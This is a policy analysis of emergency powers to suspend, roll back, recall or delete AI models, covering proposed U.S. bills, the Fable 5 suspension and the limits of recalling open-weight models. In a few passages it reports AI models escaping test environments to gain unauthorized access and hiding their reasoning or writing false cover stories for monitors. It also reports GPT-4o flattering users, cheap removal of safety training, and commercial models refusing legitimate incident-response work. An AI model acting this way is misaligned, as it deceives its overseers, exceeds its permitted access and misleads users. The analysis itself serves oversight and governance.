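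Partial measures are often better still. Suppose disabling one capability costs $2 million a day and removes 80% of the risk. That is worth doing if the daily chance of the $1 billion harm is above 0.25%. A full shutdown would cost another $18 million a day and remove the remaining 20% of the risk, so the extra step is worth taking only if the chance is above 9%. Between those two figures, the partial measure is the best choice.

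All of this assumes that the suspension prevents the harm. If half the would-be attackers would switch to another model, as Anthropic's tests suggested they could have done with Fable, the break-even for a full suspension doubles to 4%. If nobody fixes anything during the suspension, it may only postpone the disaster. Users can switch too, which lowers the cost, though a hospital that built its software around one model may not be able to switch quickly.

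### False alarms and delay

Probably few of the incidents reported to officials will involve a model that could cause a catastrophe, so even a good test for such models would produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 10 involve a dangerous model. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones. Officials who suspended every flagged model would be wrong about five times in six.

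Repeated false alarms could also make companies report less. *Congress moves at tech pace* points to aviation, where people who promptly report their own near misses almost always avoid discipline. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine developers for incidents they report early, while keeping the power to suspend the models involved.

Waiting for certainty is dangerous as well. If the daily chance of disaster were 2%, the chance of one occurring before DHS heard about the problem could reach 26% under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting period and about 6% under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period. A sensible compromise is to act within hours with a partial measure that causes little disruption, then decide on a shutdown after testing. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, but the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first.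 The Secretary could skip that step only if the danger was too close to wait.

### Ending an order

The FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the criteria or the imminent risk was gone, and would have 14 days to answer the developer's request to lift it. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

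Set criteria would have helped Anthropic and Philadelphia Electric, which had none for restarting Peach Bottom. But criteria must be specific to be useful. Requiring "adequate safeguards" would leave the decision with the Secretary, whereas requiring a certain score on a named test would let the developer know when it had done enough.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for ending them. A company could go to court or ask DHS to reconsider, but DHS would have no duty to review an order after the danger had passed. Article 93 sets no expiry date for measures either, although a provider's binding commitments at least give both sides something definite to check.

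### Political misuse

Officials who can shut down a company's main product within hours can also use that power to threaten the company. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch that broad emergency and national security powers invite abuse, but disagrees with his remedy. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's similar worry about the June order, that the government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent standard for using it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find current kill switch proposals unclear about who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it is justified.

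Officials may also overreact because voters want them to do something. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll, taken after the summer's AI incidents, in which half of U.S. adults wanted AI development paused.

Outsiders could misuse a shutdown mechanism too. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, which critics feared others could exploit. The comparison is weak for hosted models, whose operators can already cut off access, but stronger for copies on customers' own machines, where a remote switch would give hackers a new target.

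The FRONTIER Act contains several protections against political misuse. The Secretary would have to put the factual basis for a final order in writing, send every order to four congressional committees within three days, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

But there are loopholes. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might learn about the first 45 days of a suspension only from the developer or Congress. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the Secretary had already published relevant testing methods, and section 8 sets no deadline for publishing any. The Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security and have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. Requiring an outside verifier to publish its own view before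 any final order would be a better check.

These orders would be the only lawful way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could sue if officials used any other means, possibly including an informal demand. But a company that gives in to a phone call, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.6, has little reason to sue the government.

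## Shutting off a hosted model or returning to an earlier version

After officials order a shutdown, someone has to carry it out everywhere the model runs. Even if the weights have never left controlled servers, those servers may belong to several organizations, and the developer can't switch them all off.

### Everywhere the model runs

| Where it runs | Who can stop it | How fast | Evidence that it stopped |
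|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and programming interface | The developer | Within hours | Test requests from outside fail; server logs show no traffic |
| Cloud companies and other resellers | The reseller, usually at the developer's request | Within hours | The reseller's usage and billing records |
| A government's or customer's dedicated installation | Whoever runs the installation | As fast as that organization chooses | An audit or inspection at the site |
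| Running agents | The developer cuts off the model; whoever hosts the agent ends its programs | The agent's next step fails at once, but programs it started may continue | Records of the agent's actions; canceled passwords and keys |
| The developer's internal use | The developer | Within hours | Records of what its chips are running; inspection |

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic had to shut off access through its own services and ask other companies to do the same. *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site IsDown, puts Anthropic's public notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, about three and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Amazon Web Services posted a notice by 9:26 p.m. According to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions.

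GitHub, which offers Claude and other models through its coding assistant Copilot, removed Fable the same day from every version of Copilot, including phone apps, code editors and a cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). A reseller's control over its models can be very centralized. Five days later, one faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable worldwide for over an hour, until engineers reversed the change (GitHub, *Incident with Copilot Availability*, 2026).

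Repairing a model on every platform takes longer than shutting it off. In August 2025, a bug began sending some Claude requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company deployed a fix on September 4 and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16. The fix was still reaching Amazon's cloud when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each of which needs its own adjustments. If officials order a developer to add a safeguard instead of shutting the model down, the safeguard will probably reach different platforms on different days.

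A developer may have no control over a dedicated installation of its model. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was fighting a claim that it might sabotage military systems. But S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer at another hearing did not dispute a similar statement. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way.

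Only the Pentagon could stop those copies, and replacing them would take much longer than turning them off. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing Anthropic's technology from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked as the military expected.

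Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, are awkward to stop halfway. An agent can't decide what to do next once its model is shut off, but any script or scheduled job it has already started can keep running without the model. Some agent software also switches automatically to another model when the first one fails. Whoever hosts the agent has to end its programs, cancel its passwords and access keys, and check its recent actions for anything still running. If the agent runs on a customer's machines, the developer can't do this for the customer.

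### Proving that it stopped

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order. The Department of Homeland Security would then have to verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection, telemetry (automatic operating records) or another forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for verification.

The easiest way to check that a model has been shut off is to send it a request and see whether it fails, but a failed request shows only that one route to the model is closed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared one underlying model, so an order that named only Fable would have left the same weights running under the name Mythos. A developer's server logs cover more routes, but the developer controls the logs, so inspectors should compare them with a cloud company's billing records where they can.

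Inspectors could quickly tell from electricity use that a reactor was running, but they would learn little about whether a suspended AI model was, because the same chips can immediately serve another model. They could instead compute a digital fingerprint of each weight file on the servers and compare it with the suspended model's. This would catch mistakes better than deliberate evasion, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint.

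Officials may also want to know what people did with the model before it was shut off, and those records can disappear quickly. Anthropic normally kept Fable users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to help detect misuse. In September, GitHub (2026) announced that eligible enterprises could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve telemetry only after it received an order. If officials took more than a month to act, the earliest conversations would probably be gone. Records of when requests arrived, even without their contents, could still show that use had stopped.

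### Blocking some users and not others

In June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. A developer can usually guess a user's country from an internet address, billing details and a phone number, but none of these establishes citizenship. Even with all three, a developer could mistake a French engineer in Boston for an American, or an American student in Paris for a French citizen. To apply the export rules accurately, a developer would need to check each user's passport, permanent resident card or similar document.

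Business customers make this harder because the developer often doesn't know who the users are. A company that builds a tutoring app on Claude might send every student's questions through one account. Anthropic could identify the company but not the students, so the company would have to check them itself. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends that developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

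Blocking a country is easier than blocking a nationality, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. They can also borrow an account or buy access through a company abroad. Closing a cloud company's data centers in one country doesn't keep out that country's residents either, since they can send requests to servers elsewhere.

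There is little public evidence of how often people evade these limits on frontier models. Officials' suspicions about Chinese use of Mythos don't prove that anyone gained access. ASIS International notes that Anthropic has shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a country restriction doesn't deter everyone.

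An approved list is more secure, because anyone the developer hasn't vetted has no access by default. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. To use those abilities, an outsider would have to get onto the list or use the login of someone already on it. But an approved list also excludes many people. Lutnick's June 26 list for Mythos covered just over 100 organizations, while Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

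### Rolling back step by step

If only the newest version is dangerous, a rollback keeps the service running, but it takes some preparation:

1. Keep the old version complete. That means its weights and all the software around them, including the classifiers and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation.
2. Run the test that exposed the fault on the old version, to check that it doesn't have the same problem.
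3. Move users over in stages, with enough servers for all of them, and watch for errors.
4. Retest connected products, since software built for the new version may depend on a feature that the old one lacks.

In an emergency, a developer might switch first and finish the tests afterward.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback in unusual detail. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

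OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday that it was not working as intended. Late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, without changing the weights. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, and that paying users would get it later that day.

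Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seem to have caused the problem together. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

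OpenAI's automated tests before launch had mostly looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, since such trials also rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

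OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT took much longer than the shutdown of Fable, partly because the company had to keep the service stable during the switch. But sycophantic versions were in use for roughly five days, and the switch took only about one of those days. OpenAI could have prevented more harm by testing for sycophancy before launch than by switching faster.

### When going back doesn't help

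A rollback would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because the older Claude models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

An older model may also have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said tests had shown that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. The older model will usually be less capable, so going back may still reduce the overall danger. But if both models can do a particular harmful task, a user may find it easier to get the older one to do it.

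Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model, and restoring old weights won't fix it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes one such case, in which three changes to the product led to complaints about Anthropic's coding tool. The surrounding software can also hide faults. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they thought they had fixed the bug behind it, and this exposed a deeper bug. This is a good reason to store the old software unchanged alongside the old weights.

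The earlier version may no longer be in service. In June, GitHub told Copilot customers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still available while Fable was suspended. By the end of July, GitHub (2026) had scheduled Sonnet 4.6 to be retired on September 1 for nearly all customers, along with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Retiring a model from a product doesn't destroy its weights, but the company would need servers and new tests to bring it back.

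Suddenly moving users to an old version can also overload it. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the main replacement for Fable, 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice. This could be a coincidence, because the log lists no cause and several Claude models had errors on other days that week.

### Use inside the company

An order that cuts off the public may leave the developer free to keep using the model. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. A model that the public can't use could still influence later models if the developer trains them on data it generated.

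*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people want training to stop altogether.

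These sources are anonymous, but the summer's incidents support part of what they say. Fortune (2026) reported that within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting a model to employees reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but doesn't stop the model from breaking out on its own.

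The effect of an order therefore depends on its wording. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could order a company to end user access, which might still let its own researchers use the model, or to stop inference, which would end internal use too. But the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model the company has never released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover internal use directly.

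Banning all internal use would hinder repairs, because engineers usually have to run a model to find and fix its faults. An order could let named employees test the model on machines with no internet connection, but ban its use for everyday coding or for training other models.

Developers can voluntarily stop internal work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Outsiders would struggle to verify such a pause because they can't send test requests to a model that isn't offered to the public. They would need records of who had opened the weights and what the company's chips were running, and they would probably want to interview staff. The model's own explanations of its actions would be poor evidence. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal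 models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Inspectors could check a company's actions against its emergency plan if the company had published one. Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model, and OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to a digest from the design company ZURB. Meta showed no evidence of any plan. The labs may be keeping better plans private, because a company that breaks a very specific published promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing.

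## Recalling a model whose weights have been distributed

Once a developer has posted a model's weights, regulators can make the model harder to find and stop established companies from selling it, but they can't recover every copy. The most important decision is therefore whether to release the weights at all.

### Why nobody can collect the copies

A carmaker can recall a faulty car because each car has a serial number and usually a registered owner, who can't make another one. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and each copy works exactly like the original. A copy can also run without an internet connection, so the developer may never learn that it exists.

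Hosting sites count downloads, but these counts don't measure how many copies of a model exist. One company's servers may download the same files hundreds of times, and a person who downloads them once may pass them to a thousand others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* assembled the history of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the hosting site Hugging Face, but download records like these can't show where a file went after it was downloaded.

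*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it ran the servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Copies can also become more dangerous than the original. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. If the developer releases a safer version, the people who removed the safeguards are the least likely to install it.

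### What survived earlier withdrawals

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on February 24, 2023. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users quickly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. But the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that somebody also asked Meta to add a BitTorrent link to its GitHub page.

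Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The cloud company OctoAI was also running it for customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published after the withdrawal, still invited people to try it. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for Microsoft's name would not have found it. The label was accurate, because Microsoft had made WizardLM-2 by modifying Mixtral, another company's open-weight model, which would have remained available even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had been recalled.

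Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates realistic speech, on August 25, 2025. On September 5, it announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had removed the code after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft also took down the weights of the largest version, but a user had uploaded a copy on September 4, according to *vibevoice-models*, the description of a later mirror. Microsoft still links to the weights of a smaller version.

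According to the mirror's description, Microsoft's protections survive in the copies, including an inaudible watermark in the audio and a log of users' requests. The watermark might survive, but the log can't, because weights are only numbers and can't send Microsoft anything.

In 2026 Microsoft reportedly also removed its Mage-Flow image models from Hugging Face. The only source is *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, published on the anonymous site 0dev, which reported that converted copies remained available from other users. Some people copy models before any removal. A Hugging Face account called *backups* stores copies of other developers' models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

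In all of these cases, a company tried to withdraw a model without a government order. None of the models was likely to cause a catastrophe, so hosts had little reason to refuse copies. Hosting sites would probably try much harder to remove a model that could help someone make a deadly virus. But the first reposts appeared within hours or days, before any regulator could have finished an investigation.

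### What a recall can still reach

| Target | What an order could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Removal of the official page and known reposts | Renamed or modified copies, and BitTorrent |
| Cloud companies | An end to the model as a ready-made service | Customers who rent machines and load the files themselves |
| Commercial products | Replacement of the model by firms that officials can identify | Foreign firms, and products whose makers don't disclose the model |
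| Future updates | No more fixes, new versions or help from the developer | The abilities of the existing version |

Hosting sites are the most useful target, because most people look for models there first. But Casper and colleagues note that these sites already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules. A site can automatically block exact copies of a file, but this would miss compressed or slightly retrained versions.

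Cloud companies matter most in recalling the largest models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 753 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a one-terabyte drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with far more fast memory than a home computer has. Many people could therefore keep a copy, but most would need to rent machines to run it. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they run, though customers with confidential data would object to close inspection.

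The regulator also needs legal power over these companies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The order would probably bind a site that hosts the developer's official page, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights and now sells access to them, because the stranger isn't working with the developer.

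Many open-weight models may fall outside the bill, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In October, the American company Reflection AI released an open-weight model called Beam. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Beam uses 23 billion parameters per query. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so Beam would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, many times more than developers usually report.

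Copyright law is a poor tool for recalling weights. Sites routinely remove files after copyright complaints, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that weights probably don't qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. No court has settled the question. Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so the people who preserved it had permission.

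### Deleting 99% of the copies

Suppose a recall deletes 99% of the 100,000 copies of a dangerous model. That would be an extraordinary success for a product recall, but 1,000 copies would remain. If each remaining holder gives a copy to one new person every day, and the new holders do the same, there will be 128,000 copies after a week.

One person with a fast connection could make the model widely available again. If each of the 1,000 holders who still have a copy has just a 1% chance of reposting it publicly, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. To bring that chance below 50%, the recall would have to leave no more than 68 copies, which means deleting more than 99.93% of all distributed copies. Holders who ignored the recall are also probably more willing than average to repost the model.

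The share of *use* can fall much more easily. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 copies belong to large companies that together handle 90% of all requests. Shutting down those 50 copies would cut use by 90% if the companies' customers didn't switch to other copies. Deleting 99,000 copies from hobbyists' computers might hardly reduce use.

A recall would work quite well against common, moderate harms and badly against the rare catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are for. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows roughly with the number of people asking, so closing the big services prevents most of it. But a group using the model to design a weapon needs only one copy, so closing those services may not stop it.

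### Modified and derived models

A developer could try to get around an order by slightly changing the model and renaming it. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would, unless the order specifies otherwise, also apply the order to any model that anyone makes by modifying the suspended model's weights, including by compressing them or merging them with another model's.

The order would also apply to a model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings, but only if it was developed after the order took effect. A model that a company distilled a week earlier would not be covered unless the Secretary found that it was dangerous too and named it in the order. The summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention models derived from a suspended one.

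The clause extends the order to more models but not to more people. It would stop Anthropic, for example, from using a suspended model's answers to train a replacement. It probably wouldn't stop an unrelated company from selling its own modified version of the suspended model, unless the Secretary issued that company a separate order. The Secretary could issue one only if the company itself counted as a frontier developer. A company that had only modified a very large model might qualify, because the bill counts the original training toward the 10^26 threshold, but the wording is unclear.

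Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that under EU law, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model's capabilities or risks becomes a provider with its own duties. The European Commission could then address that company directly.

The American clause is also too broad in one respect. If a company bound by the order uses a suspended model's answers to train a small customer-service bot that can't do anything dangerous, the bot is banned too. The Secretary doesn't have to show that the bot inherited the danger. The Secretary could and should exempt such models in the order.

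Proving that one model descends from another is easiest when somebody has modified the original's weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that estimate whether two models were trained independently. A recall only requires comparing the suspended model with each of the others on Hugging Face, whereas mapping every relationship there would take millions of comparisons. If a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in 1,000, checking 851,000 models would produce about 850 false matches. Officials should therefore treat a match as a reason to ask for training records, not as proof. The tests are also less reliable for merged models, and people can deliberately disguise a model's origin.

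It is much harder to show that a developer trained a model on another model's answers (distillation), because the two may have completely different designs and share no weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers who release weights don't release their training data, so outsiders can't check it. The original developer might find in its logs that someone collected millions of answers. Zhou writes that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with suspected distillation. But a developer can't tell from such logs which model, if any, was trained on the answers. Investigators would need the suspected company's data or a witness.

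People also post AI-written text online, so a developer can train on a suspended model's outputs without knowing. The words "in substantial part" presumably exempt such training, but the bill gives no percentage.

### Models from China and elsewhere

A U.S. recall order is weakest against a model whose weights a foreign company has released publicly. The Commerce Department could order Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3, but a company with few assets or staff in the United States could ignore the order. Officials would have to rely on American hosting sites, cloud companies and customers to comply, and people could still download the weights from sites in China.

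This matters more as Chinese models improve. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that they were catching up with leading American models at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had not broadly banned Chinese open-weight models from commercial use. Congress was considering narrower limits on the government's own use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with a few exceptions. A provision in the Senate's defense bill would place similar limits on the Defense Department and cover "derivative models" that developers make by modifying or distilling the restricted ones.

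Such rules are easier to enforce than a general recall, because an agency can require its suppliers to disclose which models they use and cancel the contracts of those who lie. The rules wouldn't affect a criminal with a downloaded copy.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* says China is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its most capable systems. Such limits might keep the next model's weights in China, but they wouldn't bring back weights already abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern for this reason, and recommends developing tools to trace harmful models once they are circulating.

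### Steps before release

The FRONTIER Act would be most useful for controlling a model's weights before anyone has posted them. It treats making a model available for copying as deployment, so the Secretary could forbid a developer to post the weights while allowing it to keep running a hosted version.

Developers can also hold weights back voluntarily. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai released the weights three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By September 2, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and a smaller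 version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times.

Gabriel Wagner of the safety group Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues also present the release as an example of good practice, but they work for Concordia and Z.ai, so they aren't independent. The delay gave defenders a head start, but it is unclear how many of the 2,436 flaws they had fixed before the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

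*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing a model in tiers that become more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. This works only while the developer keeps the weights. If one of the tiers lets approved people download them, a single careless or dishonest recipient could leak them. LLaMA, which Meta gave only to approved researchers, had the same weakness.

A developer could instead try to make the copies expire. A license can end permission on a certain date, but this affects only people who obey it. A technical expiry date is difficult because only the software running the weights can check the date, and the user controls that software.

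The closest substitute for a recall is to distribute encrypted weights that need a key from the developer. If the developer stopped issuing keys, honest users would lose access. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who captures them at that point has a copy that works without a key. Special chips can protect the weights while the model runs, but *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that they don't protect a working copy that leaves the chip. It proposes altering a model so that it works properly only with authorization, even after later updates. TaylorMLP, a scheme of the same general kind, transforms weights so that people can run a model without seeing the originals, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) recovered the originals.

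In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and Saravanan (2024) tied models to particular hardware by making them depend on features such as how many clock cycles a chip takes to do arithmetic. The locks slowed the models very little on the intended hardware and made them much less useful elsewhere. They aimed to make unauthorized use inconvenient, and someone willing to adjust the model substantially could still get it working. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help only in niche cases, partly because smaller developers may not be able to afford the secure hardware.

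Fingerprints can help investigators identify a model, though they don't stop it from running. A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. If each customer gets a slightly different fingerprint, investigators may be able to trace a leaked copy to its source. That could deter leaks from a small group of customers, but it is of little use when anyone can download the model anonymously. Ordinary changes such as compression and further training can also erase many fingerprints.

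It may be better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defenses, because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Studies have found that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and one filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But a user can still give the model the missing documents, and filtering seems less promising against hacking, since defenders and attackers need much the same skills.

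In 2025, developers reported on their training data more often than on the other steps. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found that developers mentioned curating the data for safety for eight of them, four of them in three sentences or fewer. No developer mentioned staged release or tracing, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Other developers may have done such work without describing it.

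### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights can point to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company first asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours instead of the usual days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data to another company.

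Open weights also let researchers examine how a model works, hospitals keep patient records on their own computers, and small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Governments can run a model that no foreign company or official can switch off. TechRadar reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that the restrictions would raise costs for smaller developers. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a U.S. agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

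The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need models that will handle real attack code. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights, because a developer could give approved defenders a less restricted hosted model. But Hugging Face would have needed that approval before the attack, and would still have had to send its data to the developer.

The 2024 conclusion was also based on much weaker models. The agency was right that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere, and for that reason a reasonable regulator would still leave most open releases alone. That reasoning doesn't cover a release that gives the public a dangerous ability for the first time. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold lower for open weights than for hosted models, since the developer can't correct a mistake later. One of the two organizations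 behind this advice is itself a leading open-weight developer, so the advice is hard to dismiss as a competitor's argument.

Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by suspending a hosted one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that officials remove from a hosted model will probably be available in a downloadable one within about a year. The suspension would then mainly give defenders time to take steps such as repairing software or improving the screening of DNA orders.

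## Ordering a model deleted

A developer can restore a suspended model because it still has the weights. A deletion order is meant to prevent this by destroying every copy the developer controls, but it can't remove copies that other people have downloaded. Most U.S. experience with such orders comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which has used them against companies that misused personal data. Its best-known cases involved fairly small systems, and none was about a dangerous capability.

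### What the order has to cover

An order that just says "delete the model" is too vague, because a developer has many other files from which it could restore or rebuild the same thing. An effective order would cover:

- the final weights, identified by the digital fingerprint of each file as well as by product name
- checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work (the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model)
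- backups, including those at other sites (if a backup is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key works as well as erasing it)
- fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and models trained on the original's answers, if they have the same dangerous ability
- the training data behind that ability, and any large store of the model's answers that someone could use for distillation
- copies that cloud companies, outside testers, contractors and customers hold

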